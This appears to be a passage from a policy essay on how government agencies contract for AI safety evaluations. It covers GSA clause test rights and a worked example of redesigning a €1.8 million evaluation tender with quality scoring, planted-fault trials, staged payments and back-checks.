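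Test questions should also be kept secret, because a vendor that knows them can prepare for them. The June draft allowed unannounced tests with benchmarks that the government did not have to disclose in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. An agency that wants to use such tests should make sure its own contract allows them.

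The right to run "automated assessments" mostly covers tests that are easy to check. An agency that wants human red-teaming, staff interviews or access to a model's internals should ask for them separately and state that an outside evaluator may do the work. The vendor may be unable to grant some of this. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors are responsible for other companies' models even when they don't control them, and may depend on those companies to learn about changes. The clause also leaves out software without a language model, such as a conventional program that scores benefit claims for fraud.

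Critics worry about how officials will use the right. The tests may look for "unsolicited ideological content", and FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation found this phrase unclear. An industry group said that parts of the clause could still deter technology companies from selling to the government. Publishing the test criteria, but not the questions, would partly address the lawyer's concern.

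These rights are easier to include from the start. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows officials to add new terms to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something in return.

A right to test is of little use unless the buyer has at least one person who can judge an elicitation plan, read a model's transcripts, rerun a sample of tests and notice when a grader is wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which most agencies could never match, but agencies can borrow expertise. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership in which CAISI supplies GSA with testing tools and guidance, and the two plan checklists for other agencies. An agency can use a checklist to remember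 to ask about token budgets, but it still needs someone who can judge whether an odd answer is dangerous.

### Rewriting a €1.8 million tender

Suppose an agency has €1.8 million to test six AI models for cyber and biological risks over three years. Its original tender asks for 12 test modules a year, each with "at least 300 trials", and for staff with three years' experience. The lowest bidder wins with a price of €1.1 million. (The agency and all the figures are invented.)

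The redesigned tender spends the whole budget and divides it up in advance.

| Item | Three-year budget |
|---|---|
| Main evaluator, at a fixed €360,000 a year | €1,080,000 |
| Second evaluator with different methods | €225,000 |
| Back-checks | €200,000 |
| Retests after updates | €180,000 |
| Trial task for three shortlisted firms | €45,000 |
| Bounties for outside researchers | €40,000 |
| Outside experts on the scoring panel | €30,000 |

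Firms compete for the main contract only on quality, not price. The panel first scores the written plans, and the three highest-scoring firms go on to the trial task.

| Criterion | Weight | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Trial task | 30 | Six of ten planted faults |
| Elicitation plan | 25 | Half marks |
| Named experts and their days | 20 | Half marks |
| Threat coverage | 15 | Half marks |
| Statistical power | 10 | Half marks |
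| Conflicts of interest | – | Pass or fail |

The agency does not score bidders on past accuracy when it first awards the contract, because EU rules have long restricted this. Instead, it uses the back-check results to decide each year whether to continue the contract.

The main evaluator receives 25% of each year's fee when the agency approves its plan, 30% when it delivers its logs and other evidence, and 30% for a final report with a complete audit card. The agency holds back the last 15%, or €54,000, until the back-checks are finished. It then pays this amount if the evaluator did the work and reported it accurately, regardless of how many hazards the evaluator found.

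The agency needs more back-checks in later years, because the evaluator has less to lose. Suppose the evaluator saves €20,000 by skipping a module and earns a profit of €36,000 a year. If the agency catches it in the first year, the evaluator loses the €54,000 and two more years of profit, or €126,000 in total. Checking two of the 12 modules is then just enough, because a one-in-six chance of losing €126,000 outweighs the saving. In the second year the evaluator has only €90,000 to lose, so the agency needs three checks. In the last year it has only the €54,000 to lose, so the agency needs five. At €20,000 each, the ten checks use up the €200,000. A firm that skipped most of its modules could still gain overall, so the contract must also let the agency reclaim fees for missing work.

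The reserve for retests also has to last. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories average about two months between releases, which would mean 18 releases from one developer in three years. If the agency fully tests six of them, the reserve would pay for a €3,000 automated check on each of the other 12 and for four larger retests at €36,000.

The redesign costs €700,000 more than the lowest bid. If one model in five has a hidden serious hazard and the redesign raises the chance of detecting it from 30% to 60%, the agency would find 0.36 more hazards on average across the six models. The extra spending is worthwhile if missing a hazard costs more than about €1.9 million. If detection improves by only 5 percentage points, that threshold rises to €11.7 million. These figures exclude the agency's own staff, and half the time of one specialist could easily add €50,000 a year.

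### Small bidders, favouritism and delay

Bidding for a tender like this takes more work than filling in a price form, and small firms have fewer people to write proposals. The redesign helps them by paying for the trial task, paying the first instalment early, and keeping the second evaluator's contract small enough for a specialist team. Several small firms could also bid together, with one accountable for the whole contract. But €15,000 may not cover the cost of the trial, and a firm with four employees might have to turn down other work to take part. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, so losing even a few small teams would matter.

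Scoring quality gives officials more room to favour a friend. The planted faults limit this, because a firm either finds them or doesn't. The agency can also remove firms' names before the panel reads the plans, publish the scores, and exclude panel members who have recently worked with a bidder. None of this is foolproof in such a small field, where experts may recognise each other's methods. Someone could also leak the list of faults, so a separate organisation should plant them and keep the list until the trial is over.

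The trial and its marking might add six weeks to the purchase, which is a modest delay for a three-year contract but too long for an urgent test of a model about to be released. An agency that expects urgent work can run the trial once a year, keep a list of the firms that pass, and call on them at fixed daily rates. The full procedure would cost more than a single €30,000 test, so an agency buying only that would do better to use a firm from another public body's list and spend a few thousand euros checking part of the result.
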